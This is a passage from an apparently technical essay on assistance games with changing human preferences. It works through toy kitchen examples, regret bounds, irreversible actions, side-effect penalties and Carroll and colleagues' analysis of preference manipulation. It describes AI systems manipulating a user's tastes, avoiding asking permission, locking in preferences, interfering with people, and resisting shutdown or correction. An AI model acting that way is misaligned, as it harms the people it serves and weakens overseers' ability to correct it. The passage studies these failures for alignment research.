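| 0 | 0 | As many as it had received before | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 7 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 3 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.16 |

The last column gives the deference incentive with a rational human, just before the next signal arrives, when the variance is P + q.

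A machine that tracks change quickly also mistakes more noise for change. If the woman's preference stays at +1, the estimate of a machine that assumes q = 0.1 is below zero after about one in 175 signals. With q = 0.01, it is below zero after about four in a million.

### How high the floor is

When a person's preferences drift, the machine's expected gain from letting her decide therefore never falls below some positive minimum, however long it has observed her. No model with fixed preferences has this property. The gain comes partly from the chance that her preferences have changed since the machine last learned them.

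But the floor may be too low to affect what the machine does. At q = 0.01, Δ is about a hundredth of the 0.01 penalty for asking from the earlier examples, so the machine never asks. At q = 0.1, it asks before every cup.

Even q = 0.01 is fast drift, since the typical change over 100 signals is 1, the difference between liking coffee and not caring about it. Suppose instead that a typical change of 1 takes ten years of daily signals, so that q is about 1/3,650. The machine would still be quite open to value change, since it would follow a complete reversal in about six weeks of daily protests. But before any protest arrives, its Δ would be below 10⁻¹⁶, so it would have practically no reason to check with her first.

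The kind of change the rule allows matters more than the amount. Suppose a cup is always worth either +1 or −1 to her, and each day there is a 1 in 3,650 chance that she switches. However clear her record, the machine must assign at least that probability to a switch since yesterday, and a cup she doesn't want is worth −1. So Δ is at least 0.00027, which is more than a trillion times higher than with the slow random walk. Under the random walk, a sudden conversion is practically impossible, because a drop from +1 to −1 overnight would be about 120 standard deviations. The woman who joined a religious community changed in this way, so a designer who wants a machine to allow for people like her has to include abrupt changes in the rule. Even then, a Δ of 0.00027 is well below a penalty of 0.01.

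### Asking again

These machines receive a signal about the woman's preference with every cup, without a penalty. If she reveals her preference only when the machine asks, its uncertainty grows until asking is worth the penalty.

Suppose her answer reveals the exact value of a cup, with q = 0.01 and a penalty of 0.01 for asking. If she answers 1, a machine that considers only the next cup asks again after 34 cups, when the standard deviation of its estimate has passed 0.58. If she answers 2, it waits 106 cups. If she answers 0.2, it waits only three, because a small drift could change what it should do. A machine that planned ahead would ask sooner, since one answer helps with several decisions.

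Engineers face a similar problem with remote sensors. Yavaşcan, Çıtır and Uysal (2024), in *Optimal Sampling under Cost for Remote Estimation of the Wiener Process*, study a quantity that follows a random walk in continuous time, with a penalty for each sample and each transmission. The variance of the estimator's error grows in proportion to the age of the sample it relies on. In the simplest case, with exact and immediate answers, the squared error averages qT/2 over an interval of length T, and a penalty of c for each question adds c/T per unit of time. The total is lowest when

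T = √(2c/q)

Quadrupling the penalty doubles the interval. As q approaches zero, the interval grows without limit, as in the fixed-preference case, where the machine eventually stops asking. Yavaşcan and colleagues also allow random transmission delays. In their simulations, a policy that adapted its waiting times had a lower error than sampling at regular intervals, especially when the delays varied a lot.

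If a preference follows an ordinary random walk, the machine's uncertainty about it grows without limit between questions, which is unrealistic for most tastes. *On Adaptive Estimation for Dynamic Bernoulli Bandits* (2017) uses a bounded version by Slivkins and Upfal, in which a value that reaches 0 or 1 bounces back. If nobody observes the value for long enough, it becomes equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. By then, an old answer no longer helps the machine estimate the preference, but its uncertainty has stopped growing.

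*Not Now, Ask Later* (2021), a study of software that helps people change their habits, considers how often to ask users how demanding their programme should be. Frequent questions reveal users' preferences more accurately, but take up time and may drive them away. Users made their programmes easier over time while expecting to make them harder again very soon. A machine that serves such people should ask what they want now, because their predictions of what they will want later could mislead it.

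People seem to want an assistant to check an old preference when they have given it reason to doubt that preference. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, asked annotators in five languages to choose between replies in 500 conversations. For example, a user might say she prefers savoury food and later mention that she has been exploring local bakeries. Annotators chose 90% of the time to simply act on a preference that was still clear, but only 8.5% of the time to do so when it had become doubtful. In the doubtful cases, 82% of their choices were replies that asked, checked or offered alternatives.

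Eight language models behaved differently. In the doubtful cases, 59% of their replies mainly followed the old preference. But when Dey and colleagues gave them four candidate replies, the models picked a suitable one 82% of the time. They could usually identify when to check, but often didn't check unprompted.

### A sequence fixed before play

The machines in the kitchen need a rule for how preferences change. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a game that needs no such rule. Before play, nature fixes a sequence of T preferences, which can be any sequence. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts, and the assistant sees her action and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1. The assistant sees the reward but never the preference.

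Their measure of success is *assistance regret*:

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward the players earned)

The best fixed pair is the human policy and assistant policy that, in hindsight, would have earned the most over the whole sequence. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the share of that total the players have to match.

A fixed pair of policies can still follow changing preferences. For example, the woman's policy might be to press the left button when she wants coffee and the right button when she wants tea, and the machine's policy might be to brew the drink that matches the button. She then gets the drink she wants even if she changes her mind every morning.

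The machine's task becomes difficult when she has more possible preferences than there are buttons. It then has to choose drinks for the buttons so that one of them suits her on as many mornings as possible. This is an example of the maximum coverage problem, which is to choose a limited number of sets that together contain as many items as possible. Guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best coverage is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method can do it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove a corresponding limit for assistance games and give efficient algorithms that reach it.

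With α = 1 − 1/e, the regret of their first pair of algorithms grows no faster than about T^(3/4) over T rounds. If we ignore constants and logarithms, this bound is 1,000 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.1 per round, and it falls to about 0.03 per round after a million. In this method, the human rarely changes her policy, and the assistant uses the rewards to adapt whenever she does.

A second pair of algorithms achieves T^(1/2), or an average of 0.01 a round after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million. No algorithm can improve on this dependence on T, apart from logarithmic factors. But before the game, the players must agree on a code that lets her use a string of actions to tell the assistant which policy to follow next.

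The assistant in this game stays responsive to the human without relying on uncertainty about a lasting θ. It has no posterior that could collapse, and it attends to her every round because her action is its only clue to what she wants then. This is a promising basis for openness to value change, but it works only if she keeps signaling and the assistant can see how well each round went.

The benchmark is also easy to beat in some cases. Suppose the woman has two buttons and wants coffee or tea equally often for ten years, then cocoa or juice equally often for the next ten. The best fixed pair covers two of the four drinks, so it is right on half the mornings. A machine that changed what the buttons mean once, after ten years, could be right every morning. A machine with zero regret against the full score of the fixed pair could therefore bring her the wrong drink half the time, and one that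 only met the 63% standard could bring her the wrong drink about 68% of the time.

The guarantee also fails if preferences can change in response to the players' earlier actions. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that in some games, when nature chooses each preference after seeing the earlier rounds, regret grows in proportion to T whatever algorithms the players use.

Suppose there are three drinks and two buttons, with a reward of 1 for the right drink and 0 otherwise. The woman and the machine may randomise, but do so independently given the history of the game. Each button can lead to at most one drink more than half the time, so there is always at least one drink that she gets at most half the time when she wants it. Nature always makes her want such a drink. In hindsight, at least one of the three drinks was her preference in no more than a third of the rounds. A fixed pair of strategies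 that ignored that drink would have been right at least two-thirds of the time, so the players do worse than this pair by at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 a round on average.

With N preferences and N − 1 signals, the loss per round is (N − 2)/(2N), which approaches one half as N grows. These figures measure the loss against the full score of the best pair. Against the 63% standard, the same argument establishes a lasting loss only with at least five preferences.

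The proof assumes that nature acts as the assistant's adversary. A person whose tastes respond to her assistant is not usually trying to defeat it, so she may be much easier to serve than the bound suggests. The proof also requires her to have fewer signals than preferences, but she can say far more than two buttons allow.

### People who are still finding out what they like

A person's behaviour can also change while θ stays the same, because she is still learning what she likes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this with a standard problem named after slot machines. Each arm pays out at random around its own fixed average, and the player tries to find the arm with the highest average. In the assistive version, the human names the arm she wants, and the robot pulls that arm or a different one. She sees the payoff, but the robot sees only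 which arms she asks for and which it pulls.

If she already knew the averages and asked for the best arm more often than any other, the robot could pull the arm she had requested most. It would then make only a limited number of mistakes on average, however long the game went on.

This strategy can fail permanently when the person is still learning what she likes. Suppose the woman knows that tea is fairly good, and her first cup of coffee happens to be a bad one. She always asks for tea from then on, so the robot always makes it. Coffee may be better on average, but she never drinks it again and so never finds out. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases this happens with positive probability.

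A robot that knows the person it serves is still learning which drink she likes can sometimes serve her coffee when she asks for tea. It should do this less and less often but never stop completely, so that she keeps trying both. If she asks most often for the drink she has liked best so far, the robot can then learn which one is best for her, and its share of mistakes approaches zero.

In another version of the game, the robot chooses in each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the human choose. It learned to try all the arms first so that she could see their rewards, then let her choose while it watched, and finally pull the arm it had concluded was best for her. So it deferred to her only in the middle of the game. The human's uncertainty about θ gives the robot a reason to wait for her to learn, but θ is fixed, so that reason disappears once she has learned θ and the robot has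 learned it from her.

The benefit also depends on modelling the learner correctly. In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, one type of learner usually chose the arm that had given the best rewards so far and occasionally chose at random. A robot with the right model of her raised her total reward by 2.1. A robot that assumed she already knew her preferences lowered it by 4.0, and robots with wrong models of how she learned lowered it by 0.1 to 2.2.

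*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* reports that in several simulated settings, watching someone learn revealed more about their preferences than watching someone with settled habits, because it distinguished between possible rewards that settled behaviour could not distinguish.

But discovery and conversion call for different responses. A machine that mistook the woman's new religious practice for inexperience with coffee would keep bringing her a cup now and then, in case she turned out to like it.

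### Robots that notice a change of goal

Some robots have to keep up with preferences that change within minutes. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that helps a person cook any of 30 recipes. The person may switch recipes partway through without telling the robot.

The robot keeps several lists of the person's past actions that might still be relevant to what she is making. After each new action, it checks whether at least one list fits a known way of making one of the recipes. If none does, it infers that she has switched recipes. It then looks for earlier actions that could also belong to the new recipe, and tends to keep those that many recipes share, such as chopping fruit. To learn the new goal sooner, it does the shared steps itself, leaving her the steps that reveal what she is making.

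Ghose and colleagues compare this with an earlier method by Jain and Argall, which uses a rule for how a person's goal changes. For each goal, the method adds up the probabilities that the person moved to it from each possible previous goal, then multiplies the total by how well the goal explains her latest action.

Suppose the machine in the kitchen assumes a 1% chance each morning that the woman's preference has switched between coffee and tea. After a long run of coffee, three tea mornings in a row are enough to make tea her more likely preference, whereas the fixed-preference machine needed about 840. But someone who still prefers coffee and reaches for tea one morning in ten will, by chance, do so three mornings in a row about once every three years.

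In simulations covering all 870 ordered pairs of recipes, Ghose and colleagues' method identified the new goal more reliably than Jain and Argall's, even when the simulated cook made mistakes on 10% of her steps. Ghose and colleagues also tested both methods on a real robot, with one of the researchers as the cook. She began making a berry smoothie, then put yogurt into a glass instead of the blender. Their method quickly recognised the switch to a fruit parfait, while Jain and Argall's had difficulty identifying it until the final step. This single demonstration shows only that the method can work outside a simulation.

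The robot can recognise a switch only if the new recipe is on its list. The cook may also switch recipes without any change in values, for example after noticing that there is too little milk for a smoothie.

### When the machine knows how people change

Once θ_t is part of the state of the world, the rule by which it changes can replace θ as the constant parameter. The result is an ordinary assistance game. The machine's uncertainty about the rule can then shrink, as its uncertainty about θ did before, until it expects to learn nothing more about how her preferences change.

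The lower bound on deference still holds in this case, because its derivation already assumed that the machine knew q and r. A machine can know exactly how a preference changes and still always be uncertain about its present value. But a machine that is certain of its rule for how preferences change is not open to any change that the rule excludes.

Suppose the machine treats it as certain that a cup of coffee is usually worth 1 to the woman and that any departure from this is a passing mood that halves by the next cup. New moods keep arising, with q = 0.01 and r = 1. Then she joins her religious community, and her signals average −1 from that day on. Each protest lowers the estimate a little, but the rule moves it halfway back to 1 before the next one, so the estimate settles at about 0.95. The fixed-preference machine would have changed course after 1,000 protests. This one never does,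 although its model allows her preference to change every day and it is never certain what she wants.

A designer could let the machine learn the rule for how preferences change instead of assuming one. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes a person who moves between several modes, each with its own reward function, and a system that learns both the reward functions and how she moves between them. This protects against a wrong guess about how often she switches. It doesn't help if the way she switches changes later, unless the designer adds a rule for that too, and even then the highest-level rule in the model is always fixed.

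Other methods track changing preferences without a rule for how they change. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), the reward jumps at random, and the learning algorithm works without the probabilities of these jumps. It adjusts its estimate in steps of constant size, whereas a method for fixed rewards might shrink the steps over time. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) is about training language models on human comparisons collected over a long period. Its method assumes only that the total change in the reward is limited, and it gives older comparisons exponentially less weight.

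These methods still contain an assumption about how quickly people change. In the long run, the random-walk machine also uses steps of constant size and gives old signals exponentially less weight. When r is 1, choosing a step of 9.5% eventually gives the same estimates as choosing q = 0.01. A method that keeps only its best estimate can follow a change, but it has no posterior from which to calculate Δ, so uncertainty gives it no reason to ask about one.

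Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If a person's preferences could change in any way at any moment, nothing she did yesterday would be evidence about what she wants today. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to recover rewards that vary over time. Many different rewards explain the same behaviour, so it narrows them down by assuming, for example, that the reward switches as few times as possible. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow any sequence of preferences, but even they need the human to send a new signal every round.

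Modeling drift doesn't resolve Yudkowsky's argument about shutdown either. An AI that expects people's values to change has to stay on to keep observing them, and it will still prefer to stay on if it expects to act on those values better than people could without it. It will also resist designers who want to replace its rule for how values change, just as it would resist changes to its prior.

A better rule can help a lot, though. If the machine that modelled moods had also allowed a 1 in 3,650 chance each day of a lasting switch to −1, each protest would have raised the odds of a lasting switch over a mood by a factor of about seven on average, and five protests would have been enough. Vendrov's remedy of a better prior therefore works here if the designers foresee the kind of change the woman goes through, although it did not help her in the fixed-preference model.

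## Irreversible actions when preferences may change

In the models discussed so far, a machine that notices a change of preference can act on it. If the woman gives up coffee, the machine makes tea the next morning. In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' game, the reward in each round depends only on that round's actions and the preference at the time, so nothing the assistant does in one round limits what it can achieve in the next. Many real actions do limit later choices. A machine could track θ_t perfectly and still be unable to give the woman what she now wants, because its earlier actions had ruled it out. On a large enough scale, this could produce value lock-in.

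### A two-year contract

Suppose the machine can sign a two-year coffee contract that nobody can cancel. A year of coffee is worth 1 to the woman if she likes it and −1 if she objects to it. She likes it now, but with probability p she will come to object to it between the first year and the second. The machine can instead use a shop that sells both coffee and tea, which costs her an extra k per year.

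The contract is worth 1 in the first year and (1 − p) − p in the second, for a total of 2 − 2p. If the machine can read her wishes perfectly at the start of the second year, the shop gives her the right drink in both years, for a total of 2 − 2k. The shop is better when p is greater than k. With p = 0.1 and k = 0.05, the shop is worth 1.9 and the contract 1.8.

Suppose the machine can't read her later wishes at all. If p is below one half, its best guess in the second year is still coffee, so the shop is worth 2 − 2p − 2k. That is always 2k less than the contract, because the machine pays for an alternative it will never use.

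Between these extremes, the machine misreads her with probability e, whichever drink she wants. If e is less than p, it should follow its reading, and the shop is worth 2 − 2e − 2k. The shop is then the better choice when p exceeds k + e, so a rise in the error rate has the same effect as an equal rise in the shop's extra charge. With the numbers above, the machine should sign the contract if it would misread her more than 5% of the time.

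The machine in this example is certain what she wants today. Its only reason to keep the alternatives open is that her preferences might change. A machine that had learned a fixed θ would set p to zero and sign for any positive k.

The fixed-preference machine would have been more careful while it was still learning her preference. Suppose it thinks that, with probability q, she has disliked coffee all along, and it expects to know the truth by the second year. The contract is then worth 2 − 4q and the shop 2 − 2q − 2k, so the shop is better when q exceeds k. This is the same condition as before, with q in place of p, but evidence about her present preference pushes q towards zero without changing p.

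Signing also removes the machine's reason to consult her later. Once the contract is in force, her objection in the second year can't change what arrives, so the deference incentive Δ for that decision is zero even if the machine has become very unsure what she wants.

### Option value and the choice of menus

Economists studied this kind of problem long before AI researchers did. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a wilderness area. If development is irreversible and people may later learn what the wilderness is worth, preserving it has an extra value that is missed by calculations that ignore this learning. The result doesn't depend on risk aversion. Economists call the extra value *quasi-option value*, and OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis gives three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility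 and an opportunity to learn more. The third condition isn't met if a machine can't read the woman's later wishes, and a machine that is certain of a fixed θ acts as if the first isn't met.

Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes quasi-option value from a measure that Dixit and Pindyck developed for investments. Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that one preserves the alternatives. In the contract example it is 2p, because perfect reading raises the shop's total from 2 − 2p − 2k to 2 − 2k. The Dixit and Pindyck measure is the net value of preserving the alternatives, which here is 2p − 2k. A designer who considered only quasi-option value would keep too many alternatives open.

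Arrow and Fisher's decision-maker learns about the value of land. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, comes closer to changing tastes by modeling someone who chooses a menu now and an item from it later. If she knew what she would want, a menu would be worth as much as its best item. Kreps allows her to prefer a menu with both coffee and tea to a menu with either one alone, which economists usually interpret as uncertainty about her future tastes. With p = 0.1, and leaving out k, a second-year menu is worth 0.8 with only coffee, −0.8 with only tea, and 1 with both.

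In Kreps's model, the person makes the later choice herself, so nobody has to infer what she wants. An assistant that keeps both drinks available but chooses for her loses part of the value of flexibility whenever it misjudges her preference. Keeping options open and letting her choose are therefore more valuable together than either is alone.

Kreps assumes that a larger menu of options is never worse. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends his analysis to people who sometimes prefer to restrict their own later choices. Alice wanted a smaller menu when she asked her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, and an assistant that always kept every option open would fail her.

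### When faster change leads to more irreversible actions

One might expect an AI that allows for changing preferences to be more reluctant to take irreversible actions. This possibility partly motivated Mayer's (2024) MIT master's thesis, *Irreversible Actions in Assistance Games with a Dynamic Goal*, supervised by Hadfield-Menell. The thesis studies games on small grids of two or four nodes, where the goal changes position over time and an irreversible action permanently removes a transition from one state to another.

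When the human acted randomly or only approximately optimally, the robot took more irreversible actions the more often the goal moved. It rarely took any when the human acted optimally.

The first result differs from the contract example, where a higher p favours flexibility, because the example held the error rate e fixed. A robot watching an unreliable human needs several observations to work out where the goal is, and the faster the goal moves, the sooner those observations go out of date.

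In an extreme version of this example, the coffee contract lasts forever, the woman switches between coffee and tea with probability p each year, and each year counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The machine knows what she wants in the first year. After that, it learns what she wants either at the start of each year or only at the end. If it learns at the end, it buys whatever she wanted the year before.

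If we scale the weights on the years to add up to 1, the contract is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.9(1 − 2p)). The shop is worth 1 − k with immediate reading and 0.1 + 0.9(1 − 2p) − k with late reading. The table gives the highest k at which the shop is worth using.

| Yearly chance of a switch | Highest k, immediate reading | Highest k, late reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
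| 20% | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| 30% | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| 40% | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0 |

Faster change always makes flexibility more valuable with immediate reading, but only up to a point with late reading. If k is 0.35, the late-reading machine uses the shop when she switches in 10% or 20% of years, but signs the contract when she switches in 30%. At that rate, it gets her drink wrong so often that the alternatives aren't worth paying for.

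This would fit both of Mayer's findings, but it is a conjecture. The robot might instead have removed transitions to stop an erratic human from leaving a good position, which has nothing to do with out-of-date evidence.

Games this small can't show much about larger ones. With two nodes, removing one transition may eliminate half the ways to move between them, and the games include no partly reversible actions or unforeseen goals. The thesis provides a counterexample to the idea that expecting preferences to change is enough to make an AI cautious, but it doesn't show how common such cases would be among assistants with thousands of possible actions.

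### Rewarding an AI for what it could still do

An AI's own calculation may favour closing off alternatives, so a designer might reward it for keeping them open. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) derives such a reward from an assistance game. In this game, the human reveals her reward function at a random time, and the AI can learn nothing about it until then. Turner and colleagues compare this to a restaurant that is still empty and should prepare for a range of orders.

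They prove that the AI's expected payoff has two parts: the average reward it collects before the announcement, and its ability at that moment to do well on whichever reward function she announces. If she has a fixed chance λ of announcing it at each step, the AI should value a state s at

(1 − λ) × (average reward in s) + λ × (average of the best total achievable from s under each reward function)

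and discount the future by an extra factor of 1 − λ. If the announcement is never expected to come, only the average reward matters, which agrees with the contract example when the machine can't read her wishes.

But θ is fixed in this game too. Once the human announces a reward function, the AI can follow the best policy for it and has no further reason to preserve its ability to pursue others. If the woman announced that she liked coffee and changed her mind a year later, the AI might already have signed the contract.

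Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, use a bonus that doesn't depend on evidence about the person at all. They start from the thought that a broken vase matters because someone may later want a task done that involves the vase. Before the current task ends, the bonus in state s is

β(1 − γ) × the sum over tasks i of F(i)Vᵢ(s)

Each task is to reach a particular state. F(i) is the probability of task i, which is set equal for all states, and Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γ raised to the number of steps the agent would need to complete that task from state s. A task that has become impossible contributes nothing. When the current task ends, the factor 1 − γ drops out.

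Even after a thousand cups of coffee, a machine with this bonus would still gain from being able to make tea. This is an advantage over a reason to wait that comes from the posterior, which learning can remove. But the bonus gives as much weight to states nobody will ever want as to states people are likely to want later. The designer also has to choose β, which sets the bonus's importance. In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues used the highest value that still let the agent complete its current task.

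A simpler alternative to the future-task bonus rewards the agent for being able to return to the starting state. The agent loses this simpler bonus once it takes any irreversible step its task requires, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette, and then has no reason to avoid further damage. In one small simulated world, the agent had to push a box out of its way. With the simpler bonus, it pushed the box into a corner, where the box was permanently stuck, while with the future-task bonus it took a slightly longer route and left the box where it could still be moved. In a harder world with three boxes, an approximate version of the future-task method reduced side effects from three per episode to about one.

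Rewarding the agent for available options also gave it a reason to interfere with people. In a simulated sushi restaurant, the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt before a human could eat it, because eating it would have ruled out future tasks involving the dish. After the woman joined the religious community, a kitchen machine with the same bonus might stop her from throwing away her coffee.

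Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by comparing the agent's situation with a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The agent gets no credit for keeping a task possible if the task would have been impossible in the baseline. They prove that this removes the incentive to interfere when the environment has no randomness. When they tested the approximate version in the sushi restaurant, interference fell from 0.64 to 0.05 incidents per episode.

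The baseline has to start at the beginning of the task. Suppose the agent opens a door on its way out, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes it. If the baseline starts from the previous step, the door is already open, so the broken vase counts as the default outcome and the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. Starting from the beginning solves this, but if an assistant has run a kitchen for ten years, nobody can say with much confidence what would have happened if it had done nothing since the first day.

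### Whose options the AI preserves

*Be Considerate* (2021) explains that Krakovna and colleagues' bonus is for the agent's own ability to complete future tasks. Suppose the machine locks the pantry and keeps the only key. It can still make either drink, so it keeps its bonus, but the woman can no longer make anything without the machine's help. Turner and colleagues warn that an AI that increases its own ability to pursue many goals may prevent people from correcting it. Their game omits this danger because the AI cannot delay or block the human's announcement.

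An earlier method by Turner, *attainable utility preservation*, reduces the problem by penalising actions that either raise or lower the AI's ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals. It measures the change for each goal compared with doing nothing, then subtracts the average size of those changes from the reward. The AI would therefore be penalised for taking the key if that made it better able to pursue those goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method by adjusting the weight of the penalty while the AI operates, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* combines a penalty of this kind with separate rewards for accepting shutdown and telling the truth, because a truthful AI could still leave out something important and do irreversible damage that the human never approved.

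Developers of language-model agents can apply a more direct rule and sort actions by how far they can be undone. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, study agents whose users change their instructions partway through a task. They distinguish four kinds of action: those that leave the world unchanged, such as reading a file; those that can be exactly reversed, such as creating a file; those that can only be compensated for, such as sending an email that later needs a correction; and those that can't be repaired, such as deleting the only copy of some data. If a new instruction conflicts with an irreparable action the agent has already taken, no planning method can fully satisfy that instruction.

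Planning can still limit the loss. In simulated tasks, Zhai and colleagues' method went back only to the first conflicting action that it couldn't exactly reverse. It did about as well as starting again and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. An agent can also leave irreversible steps until late in the task, when fewer changes of mind are still to come.

*Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts actions into five classes of reversibility and, by default, requires the agent to ask for approval before actions in three of them. This rule doesn't depend on how sure the agent is about its user's wishes, so the agent would keep asking long after Δ had become negligible. But the rule classifies one action at a time, so it can miss irreversible effects that build up over many actions. If the kitchen machine buys only coffee for ten years, it can switch to tea after any purchase until the village's only tea shop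 closes for lack of customers.

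## When the assistant can influence the preferences it serves

So far, the machine has not caused the woman in the kitchen to change her mind. But a machine that makes someone's drinks every day will affect what she likes. It could accustom her to sugar, or keep away people who might interest her in tea. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues showed that preferences that react to the players can be impossible to serve well. The opposite danger is that an AI will steer people toward preferences that are too easy to serve.

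Carroll and colleagues model this with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP. Like an assistance game, it has states, actions and a set Θ of possible values of θ. Here θ covers everything that affects how the person judges an action, including her beliefs and moods. But the transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the joint probability of the next state and the next θ, so the AI's action a can affect both. Each θ has a reward function that can score any action, even one taken when the person has a different θ.

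The designer still has to choose which θ to use to score each step. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under every θ the person could come to have.

### Manipulation or lock-in

Suppose the woman likes plain coffee. A plain cup is worth 1 to her and a syrupy one −1. But a single syrupy cup would give her a permanent sweet tooth, and by her new standard a syrupy cup is worth 3 and a plain one 0. The machine will make ten cups.

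| Preferences that score each cup | Plain coffee every time | Syrup every time |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has when the machine serves it | 10 | 26 |
| Those she had at the start | 10 | −10 |
| Those she has at the end | 10 | 30 |

The first row is the *real-time reward*. The first syrupy cup loses 1 and the other nine together gain 27, so a machine that maximises this total gives her syrup, although she would have refused it. It would gain nothing by doing this if it had only two cups to make, but it would gain with three or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simple class of DR-MDPs with two reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. An AI with a long enough horizon will cause the change if the best long-run average reward after it, measured by the new reward function, is higher than the best average without it, measured by the old one. They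 argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks maximise something close to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

A machine that maximises the *initial reward* won't give her a sweet tooth, because her initial preferences rate syrup very badly. But it also opposes changes she would welcome. Suppose her sister is coming to stay and will teach her to enjoy tea. After that, she would pour away the coffee and make tea. Each cup would then be worth 3 to her, but it is worth nothing by her initial preferences. The machine scores 0 if the visit goes ahead and 10 if it doesn't, so it would accept any penalty below 10 to have the visit cancelled. This is true even if she is looking forward to acquiring the taste, because the reward functions in this model score actions and can express her wishes about her future preferences only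 indirectly.

This is value lock-in on a small scale. Relearning her reward function every year might not end it, because if the machine has kept her preferences from changing, it will get the same answers each time.

Maximising a person's initial reward doesn't always keep their preferences from changing, though. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that maximises his initial reward encourages him to become a poet, which changes his preferences, and then keeps him a poet however miserable he is.

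### Why uncertainty doesn't remove either incentive

Suppose the machine is unsure whether the woman now likes plain coffee (60% probability) or tea (40%). The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Over ten cups, the machine can expect 6 if it serves its best guess and 10 if it asks her first. But syrup is still worth 26 by the real-time reward, whichever drink she likes now. The machine has no reason to ask, because her answer couldn't change what it does.

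The machine also has a reason not to ask her permission. If she judges by her present taste, she will refuse the syrup, which is a mistake under the real-time reward. The machine will then score at most 10, so its deference incentive Δ is 10 − 26 = −16.

Uncertainty about whether the syrup will work makes little difference. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that she comes to like it, and the machine otherwise goes back to a drink she is known to like. The expected total reward is still −1 + 27/2 + 9/2 = 17.

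Uncertainty can even create an incentive to manipulate. Suppose a syrupy cup would be worth only 1 to her after the change, the same as the right drink is worth now. Ten syrupy cups then score 8. If the machine knows her present taste, it scores 10 by serving the right drink, so it has no reason to change her taste. If it doesn't know her taste and can't find out, it expects only 6 from guessing, so it does better by giving her a taste it knows how to satisfy.

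A machine that maximises initial reward has a reason to consult the person it serves while it is still learning what she wanted at the start. But after her preferences changed, her behaviour would mainly be evidence of the new ones. If she is the machine's only source of information about the old ones, its uncertainty gives it another reason to stop her preferences from changing.

Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows every reward function the person could have and how she changes from one to another. The conflict between manipulation and lock-in arises anyway, so more evidence about her preferences can't resolve it.

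### Eight ways of keeping score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment for people whose preferences change, and find a fault in each.

| Notion | What the AI maximises | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step's value by the preferences the person has then | It pays to make her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Every step's value by her preferences at the end | It gives the AI an even freer hand, because her earlier objections count for nothing |
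| Initial reward | Every step's value by her preferences at the start | It tends to produce lock-in, and can leave her miserable by her later standards |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step's value by the preferences she would have had by then without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on those preferences, and may still push her away from them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, provided that her preferences develop as they would have without the AI | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
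| Myopic reward | The present step's value only | Some manipulation pays off at once, and the AI can't plan |
| Privileged reward | Every step's value by one chosen set of preferences | Somebody has to choose the set, and the AI may still push her away from it |
| ParetoUD | A policy that every possible version of her finds at least as good as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

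Under final reward, the kitchen machine would choose syrup even with only one cup to make, because the cup scores 3 by the taste it creates. This is probably the most surprising failure, since judging things in hindsight sounds wise. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons has something in common with final reward. A rater judges an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled her.

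Making the AI myopic removes some kinds of manipulation but makes others more attractive. It would protect the woman from the syrup, because the first cup loses 1, but it doesn't protect people from clickbait, which raises clicks immediately and damages their trust in the recommender later. A longer horizon lets the AI account for that damage, and Carroll and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

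ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It permits influence only if every version of the person would accept the resulting policy. If the woman makes herself plain coffee when the machine does nothing, ParetoUD rules out syrup, because the version of her who drinks plain coffee is worse off. It would rule out her sister's tea lessons for the same reason if the machine gave them.

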